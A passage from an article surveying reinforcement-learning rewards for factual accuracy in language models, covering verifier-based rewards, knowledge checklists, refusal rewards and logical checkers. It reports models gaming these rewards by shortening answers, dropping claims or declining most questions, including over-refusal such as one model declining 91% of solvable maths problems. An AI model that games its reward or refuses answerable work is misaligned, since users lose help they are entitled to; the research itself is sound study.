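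This is weaker evidence against graded rewards than it seems, because Tong Chen's team describes its graded reward as VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that fixed the same problem in Meta's experiments. The team also stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the binary model kept its skills. The graded model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the rule doesn't seem to have protected it the same way.

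Comparisons with three other variants support the binary design more directly. One converted VeriScore to pass or fail at a 50% threshold, another rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, and the third had the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three gave a worse balance of accuracy and general quality than binary RAR. The benefit seems to depend on both judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit.

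In biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about three-quarters of its false claims and learned no new facts. The pattern was similar on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, where wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, mostly because the model declined 55.2% of the questions. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

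### A checklist of what the model knows

KLCF avoids searching during training, and it rewards a model for covering facts as well as for avoiding errors. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. Software extracts the claims and checks them against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question that the model has already shown it can state. The checklist has a similar role to the rubrics that *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses to reward long answers.

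During training, a small verifier marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives two scores:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

The checklist can't say anything about other claims, so a third score, truthfulness, covers every claim in the answer. It is the average of the probabilities that a second model assigns to the claims being true. This model has the same base as the policy and learned from the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. In the best version, the factual part of the reward is

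¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

Smaller terms cover style, format and length.

Suppose the checklist for Marie Curie has five facts: she was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, won the physics prize in 1903, won the chemistry prize in 1911, and married Pierre Curie. The sentence with the wrong date states that she was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the physics prize in 1911. It matches two items, contradicts one and omits two, so its recall is 0.40 and its precision is 0.67. If the truthfulness model gives 0.9 to each of the sentence's five true claims and 0.3 to the wrong date, the truthfulness score is 0.80 and the total is 0.67. Deleting the wrong date would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.40, while correcting it would raise both.

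The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained without SFT. The LongWiki prompts, part of *HalluLens*, require long answers about Wikipedia topics. Coverage is the number of accepted claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred an answer over the base model's on LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore precision | LongWiki coverage | LongWiki precision | Preferred |
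|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the model much more accurate but cut coverage almost in half. Rewarding the checklist alone did little for accuracy. Using both rewards raised precision without reducing coverage, and the 7B and 32B models improved similarly. The preference figures look impressive partly because they compare the trained model with a base model that was not trained to answer questions.

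Adding a count of claims to the FActScore reward also solves much of the problem. Li and colleagues tested this combination starting from a fine-tuned model. On measures that combine precision and coverage, the trained model scored 0.610 on LongWiki (0.651 with KLCF), 0.685 on LongFact (0.692 with KLCF) and 0.247 on Factory (0.242 with KLCF).

When asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the standard Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave her birthday as 18 April and said she took her master's degree at Columbia. After KLCF training, it correctly gave 3 February and New York University. The model can't have learned these facts from Wikipedia through the reward, since the checklist contains only claims it had already made in its own samples. Training probably made it better at choosing the right version. The new answer is also far longer, and much of the added text is vague, such as a statement that she often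 speaks at conferences and universities.

### What the checklist saves and what it misses

With many requests running at once, KLCF's factual reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. A training step took 212 seconds with KLCF and 1,141 with FActScore. Preparing the checklists and training the extra models took about 20 hours, which the time saved per step would offset after about 78 steps.

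Li and colleagues say these materials can be reused for models of other sizes. Reusing them would save time but weaken the reasoning behind the method, because a checklist made from one model's answers doesn't describe what another model has learned.

The truthfulness model is also less reliable than a search. For the 14B policy, it was 83.5% accurate on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. But in the claims collected for training, Wikipedia supported about 21 for every one it refuted. If the model were equally accurate on true and false claims, then in every thousand claims it would correctly label about 38 of the 46 false ones as false, but would also label about 157 true ones as false. Training would then discourage true claims about four times as often as false ones, which may be one reason why training on truthfulness alone made the policy so cautious.

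The other limit is the base model's knowledge, because the checklist can't reward a fact that the model never states. Li and colleagues accept this as a consequence of training a model to express honestly what it has already learned.

### Putting the verdict where the claim is

All of these systems combine their verdicts into one number for the whole answer, whereas an earlier method, RLFH, attaches each verdict to the claim it concerns. In RLFH (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*), the policy splits its own answer into claims and compares them with Wikipedia. It labels each claim correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for claims it had hedged, and rates how informative the claim is from 1 to 5. PPO then uses a reward placed at the word where each claim ends, which is larger for important claims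 than for minor ones. A second reward, given for each sentence, increases with the sentence's informative content to discourage brief answers and refusals.

The researchers trained the models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and also tested them on biographies. Llama 3.1 8B's incorrect facts per biography fell from 12.5 to 11.0, while its correct facts fell slightly, from 17.6 to 17.3. Qwen2.5-7B's incorrect facts fell more, from 23.1 to 15.5, but its correct facts also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of biography requests it answered dropped from 73% to 59%. The informativeness reward evidently didn't stop Qwen from becoming more cautious.

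Rewarding individual claims worked better than giving one reward to the whole answer. Averaged over three tests, Llama's precision was 63.9% before training. After training, it was 64.7% with a single reward, 66.9% with rewards for each sentence and 68.6% with rewards for each claim.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy acting as its own judge could approve its own errors. In their experiments, this setup performed at least as well on average as the fixed outside judges they tried, although those were also small models.

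### Graded and binary rewards side by side

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a graded reward like Meta's, including terms for detail and relevance, and with binary RAR. These were baselines for their own method, calibration-aware generation. Each table cell gives precision, then coverage, averaged over five of the test sets Meta used. Coverage here is the number of accepted claims relative to a typical answer, capped at 100%.

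| Model | Untrained | Graded | Binary | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

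Neither reward is clearly better. On a score that combines precision and coverage, they are never more than 0.7 points apart, and the binary reward leads by 0.1 points on average. This fits the suggestion that the graded reward did badly in Tong Chen's comparison because it had no relevance term.

Surprisingly, neither reward raised precision by more than 2.4 points, and most of the Llama models' improvement came from saying more. Yet Meta's team reported a precision gain of 23.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On biographies, Tong Chen's team cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8% with the binary reward, while Luo and colleagues measured an increase from 69.3% to 70.4%.

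Luo and colleagues trained on different questions, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and used GPT-5 as the checker in their tests. They may also have tuned the baselines less carefully than the teams that invented those methods. Whatever the cause, developers can't count on getting the original gains in a new setting.

Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points without using a reward. VeriScore first checks each step of a model's reasoning, and software labels the step reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and SFT teaches the model to write both the labels and the cautious answer.

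The threshold for calling a step reliable follows the same logic as KnowRL's break-even point. Values around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best on three of the test sets.

This method also lowered the Qwen models' coverage by up to 6.4 points. Their final answers became 56% to 63% shorter after training, which for the two smaller models included learning from a larger one. Much of the gain in precision again comes from leaving out doubtful claims.

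### When the verifier is wrong

*VeriFastScore* (2025), which introduces a faster version of VeriScore, reports a manual check of 401 of its verdicts and estimates that 8.5% were wrong. In 76% of the errors, or about 26 cases, the verifier had accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. The other 8 or so were false rejections. False acceptances are the greater danger in training, because the policy can learn to write unsupported claims that the verifier accepts.

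False rejections matter more for an all-or-nothing reward. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a fully correct answer with 30 claims would fail 45% of the time. This helps explain why binary RAR checks the whole answer for contradictions instead of requiring support for every claim.

Errors also arise before checking starts. In *VeriFact* (2025), GPT-4o counted an average of 1.22 facts missed by SAFE's extraction and 0.86 missed by FActScore's. A false claim that the software never extracts can't lower the reward. *EAVer* (2026) says that most methods check each claim separately, which leads to repeated searches. Its verifier groups related claims and keeps the evidence for reuse.

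Some claims have no definite verdict. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged claims in news reports written by AI, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.39. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed on how strictly to read a claim, such as how many countries must hold an opinion for "most states" to be accurate.

The choice of verifier and evidence can also change the result more than training does. On Factory-Hard, Xilun Chen's team measured Llama 3.1 8B's precision at 22.2% before they trained it, while Luo and colleagues measured 58.9%. Luo's version may have had preliminary training in reasoning, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Precision figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

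### Web pages or a graph

The main advantage of text over a graph is coverage. Curie's teaching job in Sèvres was missing from the small graph in the first example, but a search would find it easily. Text can also support claims that don't fit into a triple, such as why a law failed or how an engine works. But when Li and colleagues checked claims from their 14B model against the whole of Wikipedia, 17% were labelled "not enough information".

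Checking claims against a graph gives clearer verdicts. Many of VeriFastScore's false acceptances came from evidence about a similar entity, or about the same kind of event at another time or place. A graph that stores Curie's two Nobel Prizes as separate relations prevents this confusion, provided that the software matches the claim to the right relation.

Clear verdicts are useful only if the triples are right, and removing bad triples reduces coverage. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested rules for filtering DBpedia, a large graph extracted from Wikipedia. Up to 98% of the triples that passed were correct, but the rules kept only about 75% of the correct ones. A reward that counted facts missing from the filtered graph as errors would then penalize a model for stating the correct facts that the rules had removed.

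A graph could also help with recall. Web pages don't list what a good answer should contain, so KLCF has to sample the model eight times to make such a list. A graph already lists the facts linked to Marie Curie, but someone would still have to choose which of them belong in an answer. Rewarding the model for covering a long list of minor facts would encourage the same kind of filler that the relevance term was meant to remove.

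## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Checking the claims in an answer often makes a model more cautious as a side effect. Developers can also encourage caution directly by giving "I don't know" its own score in the reward. The model guesses if that score is too low, and declines questions it could have answered if the score is too high.

### Why refusals disappear in training

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and an error or refusal earns 0, a refusal always gets the lowest possible score. GRPO therefore makes refusals less likely when another sampled answer is right, and the reward provides no learning signal when none is right. A habit of answering that the model learns on easy questions also carries over to hard ones.

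When Ren and colleagues scored refusals as errors in KnowRL, the refusal rate rose at first. Later in training it dropped sharply and wrong answers became more common, so a short test run might not have shown the problem.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this loss on unanswerable questions. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

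OpenAI's o3-mini made the unanswerable questions by editing ordinary ones, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. If the words "starting with 1" are deleted, the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

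Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of human-written unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. The last column averages scores on five mathematics tests.

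| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

A short calculation shows why a larger share of unanswerable questions costs accuracy. Suppose a share q of the questions has no answer, and the policy can't tell which ones. If it has a chance p of solving an answerable question, it earns q on average by declining and (1 − q) × p by answering. Declining pays when

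p < q / (1 − q)

If 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, the policy gains by declining a question only when it has less than an 11% chance of solving it. If half are unanswerable, the policy gains by declining every question, unless it can recognise the unanswerable ones. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable questions to 45% when they made up half of the training set. The smallest model declined almost no questions until 30% of the training set was unanswerable.

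Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits, which were meant to make questions unanswerable, and judged about 87% of them correct. Training therefore sometimes rewards the model for refusing a question that has an answer.

Shi and colleagues conclude that their models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but their factual questions don't establish this. Those questions were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Including answerable ones would have revealed such a habit. The reward still gives 0 for declining an answerable question, so a model that never learned a particular date loses nothing by guessing it.

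### Three scores instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, extended the reward to refusals on answerable questions. A right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward, which gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers.

With the three-valued reward, a refusal scores above the group average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The group of answers about Marie Curie's prize contained one right date and two wrong ones, so "I don't know" became more likely. With two right dates and one wrong one, it would have become less likely. Training therefore encourages refusals less as the model gets better at a question. A group discourages refusals only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe every group with a right answer as doing so.

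They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Precision on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| With documents, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
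| With documents, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| From memory, untrained | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| From memory, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| From memory, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |

The binary reward gave the most right answers but almost eliminated refusals, and when the model answered from memory, it raised the share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2%. The three-valued reward cut errors by more than half, both from memory and with documents. Part of the improvement with documents came from additional right answers, while the improvement from memory came entirely from declining to answer.

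These refusals were selective. Declining at random would have left precision from memory at 47%, but it rose to 70%. Wei and colleagues found that the model trained with three scores declined 84.5% of the difficult questions that almost none of their models could answer, even with documents, compared with 24.0% of all questions. This is much stronger evidence of self-knowledge than KnowRL's results, where the model had almost no right answers to lose by declining.

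Changing the reward for a refusal moves the break-even chance. The next table shows three settings for the same model with documents.

| Reward for declining | Break-even chance | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of errors and 1.1 points of right answers. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 points of errors but also 6.1 points of right answers. About 63% of the answers lost in the second step were right, which fits the formula's prediction that this step removes answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Each row is a separate training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

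The reward also depends on accurate grading. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model answered only 3.6% of the questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest. A likely reason is that such programs reject correct answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time and the program accepts 80% of those answers, its apparent success rate is 48%, and declining earns more reward on average than answering. Once every sampled response is a refusal, the rewards are all equal, so training can't get the model to answer again.

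The results were weaker on other questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several reasoning steps, the trained Llama model answered 8.2% correctly from memory and 16.0% incorrectly, so it would have earned a higher reward by declining everything. The gains were also smaller for a larger model. Averaged over four question sets, Llama 3.3 70B's error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its share of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

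### The same reward in another group's tests

Ren and colleagues used TruthRL as a baseline for KnowRL, with the same two models and 300 SimpleQA questions. TruthRL reduced errors from 76.3% to 56.0% for the Skywork model and from 78.0% to 61.0% for the DeepSeek model. KnowRL reduced them to 60.3% and 57.7%, so TruthRL did better on Skywork and KnowRL did better on DeepSeek.

Training did not reproduce the selective refusals reported in TruthRL. Precision rose only from 3.0% to 3.8% for Skywork and stayed at 2.1% for DeepSeek. Skywork gave seven right answers before and after training, and DeepSeek went from five to four. These counts are too small to show much skill in choosing which questions to decline.

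Ren and colleagues then repeated the test with five sampled responses to each question. KnowRL now made fewer errors than TruthRL with both models, 40.2% against 49.1% for Skywork and 48.3% against 50.7% for DeepSeek. But its precision was slightly lower with both, so its lead came from declining more often.

### When a model declines too much

Teaching refusals by imitation can do more damage. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, a supervised fine-tuning method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The original model solved 83.0%, and the one trained with three reward scores solved 84.6%.

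A small reward for refusals can also have large effects. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right short answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. Declining therefore earns a higher expected reward than answering only if the chance of being right is below 10%. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on a mixture that included TriviaQA questions, mathematics problems and tasks with long answers. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

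| Model and test | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 2.0% → 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% | 47.0% → 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% |

The models gave many more right answers on TriviaQA, which also supplied training questions, but not on SimpleQA, where they mostly learned to decline. Their precision on SimpleQA rose from about 4% to 12% or 13%, just above the 10% break-even point. The models learned caution first; in MiMo's training, errors fell quickly during the first 40 steps, and right answers increased markedly only afterwards.

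For long answers, the main reward was 1 if the supplied text supported every claim and 0 otherwise. Answers with little detail received a penalty of up to 0.2. A fully supported answer with minimal detail therefore scored 0.8, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim scored 0. On questions about a supplied document, training raised the share of MiMo's answers that were fully supported from 35.0% to 79.4%, but reduced the average number of claims from 14.2 to 5.4. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were accurate gives about 12 accurate claims per answer before training and 5 after.

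Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct, so refusals made some results look better. On biographies written from memory, the share of Qwen's answers without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2% after training. But when they read the answers, they found that the trained model had declined about 30% of these requests.

The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. The training had taught it to follow the instruction, so a developer who left it out would lose the benefit.

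Wang and colleagues tried to restore detail by rewarding answers for containing as many claims as the untrained model's. The answers became longer, but the method was the least accurate of those compared.

### Rewarding what an answer should include

*From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026), by several of the same researchers, replaces the count of claims with a rubric for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer should cover, and another model merges the lists. Some points are required and others optional:

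coverage = 0.8 × required points covered / all required points, if any are missing

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × optional points covered / all optional points, once none is missing

Suppose a rubric on Marie Curie has four required points and two optional ones. An answer with three required points and both optional ones gets 0.6, because the optional points don't count yet. Adding the missing required point raises the score to 1.

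The full reward is

reward = 0.5 × supported + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preferred

Here "supported" is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and "preferred" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

This formula still favours caution. An answer that covers the whole rubric and wins the comparison but contains one false sentence scores 0.5. A short, fully supported answer that covers one of four required points scores 0.58, even if it loses the comparison. A bare refusal would also score 0.5, since it contains no unsupported sentence, but the researchers gave extremely short answers a fixed penalty. They added this penalty after a DeepSeek model rewarded only for support began shortening its answers within a few training steps.

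The table shows how different rewards affected Qwen3-4B. The first three result columns show averages across four long-answer tests, some of which supply a document. CL-bench is a separate test that uses its own checklists.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% |
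| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less. The model also got worse at creative writing, an unrelated task. A judge preferred its text to a fixed comparison text 10.8% of the time, down from 20.8% before training. The full reward modestly improved every measure in the table. An 8B DeepSeek model showed the same pattern more strongly. Its coverage was 36.4% before training, 16.3% after training on support alone, and 46.1% after training on the full reward.

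The reward and the coverage score both come from the rubrics, so CL-bench is better evidence that the approach transfers. Qwen gained only one point there. Rubrics also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When Qwen wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers had no unsupported sentences before training, compared with at most 1% after training with any of the rewards.

### Where the strongest models stand

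Commercial models know far more than the small models in these experiments, but they differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by an independent benchmarking firm, reports three figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a refusal counts as zero. TruthRL's reward uses the same scale.
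- **Hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals and partial answers.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is roughly 57%.

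OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rates don't mean that more than half of the models' answers are false, and Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

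The top models have recently improved by answering more questions correctly, not by refusing more often. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies that 24% of its answers were wrong and 9% were refusals or partial answers. Fable 5.2 has about the same share of refusals and partial answers, but its share of correct answers is 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers is correspondingly lower. The questions may differ between the two versions, but the current one leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025.

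These figures measure behavior and don't show how the companies trained the models. Gemini's low rate could come from a reward for refusals, from instructions or from some other part of its training.

### How much refusal is worth accepting

The case for more refusals depends on how much harm a false answer does. Wei and colleagues argue that in law or medicine a confident error can do far more harm than an admission of ignorance. With documents, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points, compared with the binary reward. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, these results suggest that the three-valued reward is better whenever a wrong answer does at least about 18% as much harm as a right answer does good.

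The trade-off soon worsens as a model becomes more cautious. Raising the reward for refusals from 0 to 0.5 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of a drug dose, but probably not of a film's release date or a research lead that the user will check anyway. The calculation also leaves out the time a user can lose when the model refuses.

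Wang and colleagues conclude that the right balance between detail and accuracy depends on the application. One model often serves many applications, so developers would like to set the balance in the prompt. Wang's experiment shows that an instruction can switch refusals on and off. Setting a level in between is harder, since the models in Moon's experiment barely changed their behaviour when the prompt stated a different break-even chance.

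## Rules and logical checkers, alone and combined with human preferences

A grader normally needs the correct answer to mark a response right or wrong, but a logical checker needs only rules, such as the grammar of a programming language or the principle that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Its verdicts are exact when a model writes in a formal language. However, most factual answers are prose, which can obey every rule and still be false. Several teams have therefore combined rules or reference facts with human preferences.

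### From an error report to a reward

*RLSF* (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback; Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) uses the output of logical checkers as a training reward. A tool such as a compiler examines what the model writes and returns a certificate, a record of what is wrong and where. A simple function turns the certificate into a separate reward for each word or symbol, and PPO trains the model on these rewards.

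In the first task, the model translates line-by-line descriptions of a program into the programming language C++. A compiler lists the lines that contain errors. If there are none, software runs the program on a set of tests. The reward for each symbol is:

reward = 0, in a line with an error

reward = 1 + share of tests passed, in any other line

A program that doesn't compile counts as passing no tests. If a ten-line program has an error in line four, the symbols in that line get 0 and those in the other nine lines get 1. If the model fixes the line and the program passes three of its four tests, every symbol gets 1.75.

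Three more tasks come from chemistry. The model writes molecules as strings of symbols, and software checks for invalid notation and impossible bonds. The software also applies a few simple rules, such as that a reaction's product can't contain atoms that weren't in the starting materials. The last task is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.

The table compares RLSF with a single yes-or-no reward for the whole output. "Exact match" means the molecule is the same as the recorded one.

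| Task | Model | Measure | Before RL | Yes-or-no reward | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write C++ code | CodeGemma 2B | Tests passed | 9.9% | 24.7% | 41.3% |
| Write a molecule from a description | Galactica 1.3B | Exact match | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Predict a reaction's product | Galactica 1.3B | Exact match | 8.0% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Find the starting materials | Galactica 1.3B | Exact match | 22.3% | 26.1% | 34.5% |
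| Game of 24 | Llama 2 7B | Games solved | 1% | 1% | 26% |

RLSF did better on every task. The coding result overstates the value of locating errors, because the yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while RLSF also rewarded passing tests. The share of programs that compiled rose by less, from 54.9% to 64.0%.

Code and arithmetic puzzles don't test knowledge of the world. The chemistry tasks come closer, since the product of a reaction is a fact. But the software checks only whether an answer is possible, so a molecule can pass without being what the reaction produces. After RLSF, 99.8% of Galactica's predicted products were valid molecules, and 19.8% matched the recorded product. Some of the valid products that didn't match may also be right, because Jha and colleagues chose questions with more than one acceptable answer.

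The method requires the final output to be in a formal language, and none of the five tasks scores factual statements in prose. Applying the method to prose would first require software to translate each sentence into logic. The checker would then check the translation exactly, but the translation might not match the original sentence.

### Rules about the world

Rules can also describe categories of things. A declarative constraint states what must be true without specifying how to check it. An ontology collects such constraints, along with the categories and relations they refer to. A program called a reasoner derives what follows from the constraints.

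Suppose the ontology contains the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, along with the facts that a seahorse is a fish and that every fish is a vertebrate. If a model writes that a seahorse is a plant, the reasoner infers that the seahorse is also a vertebrate and reports a contradiction. It can do this without a stored fact about whether seahorses are plants, whereas a lookup in a knowledge graph would need such a fact, or a rule like this one, to reject the claim.

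Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small system of this kind for engines. A classifier translates a sentence into logic, and a reasoner called HermiT checks it against an ontology. If they conflict, the system writes a new prompt that explains the contradiction. The test used only four statements, and the reasoner flagged the two that conflicted. The researchers simulated the language model's corrections by hand, so the test doesn't show whether the checker makes a model more accurate.

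One of the rejected statements was that a battery causes an oil engine to fail. Yet a flat battery can stop a petrol car from starting, so the verdict depends on how the ontology defines "engine" and "failure". A reasoner enforces the ontology as written, including any mistakes and simplifications.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) check many of a language model's answers together against weighted rules. They ask the model yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and store each answer with the model's confidence in it. Software then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, which is the sum of the model's confidence in each answer changed and the weight of each rule broken.

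For instance, the model might assign a confidence of 0.9 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a swallow is a fish". If the rule against being both has a weight of 1, keeping both answers adds a penalty of at least 1. Dropping "bird" adds 0.9 and dropping "fish" adds 0.6, so the software drops "fish". (The real system also rescales the confidences.) The software can then add the corrected answer to the model's prompt. In one case, the model answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included the statement that swallows are not fish.

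Kassner and colleagues report that these corrections made the answers both more consistent and more accurate. But the language model doesn't change, and the method depends on the model being more confident in the true answer. If the two confidences were reversed, the software would drop "bird" and classify a swallow as a fish.

### Consistent and still false

A reward based only on logical rules can give false statements the same score as true ones. Suppose the rules are that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, and that all plant cells have walls. A model then writes, "A sea cucumber is a plant. Its cells have walls." Both statements are false, since sea cucumbers are animals without backbones and their cells have no walls, but they break neither rule. The true statements, that a sea cucumber is not a plant and that its cells have no walls, also satisfy both rules, so the two pairs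 would get the same score.

Training on rules alone can even favour the false version. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, explain this problem and a way to avoid it. They don't use reinforcement learning. Instead, they train the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far its beliefs are from satisfying a rule:

loss = −log(probability that the rule holds)

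One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. The model breaks it only by believing the first part and denying the second, so

probability that the rule holds = 1 − P(flower) × (1 − P(mortal))

They fix this by also requiring known facts to be true. If the training data includes the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the probability in the loss becomes P(flower) × P(mortal). The table shows both versions calculated with invented probabilities.

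| Model's beliefs | P(flower) | P(mortal) | Loss, rule only | Loss, rule and known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
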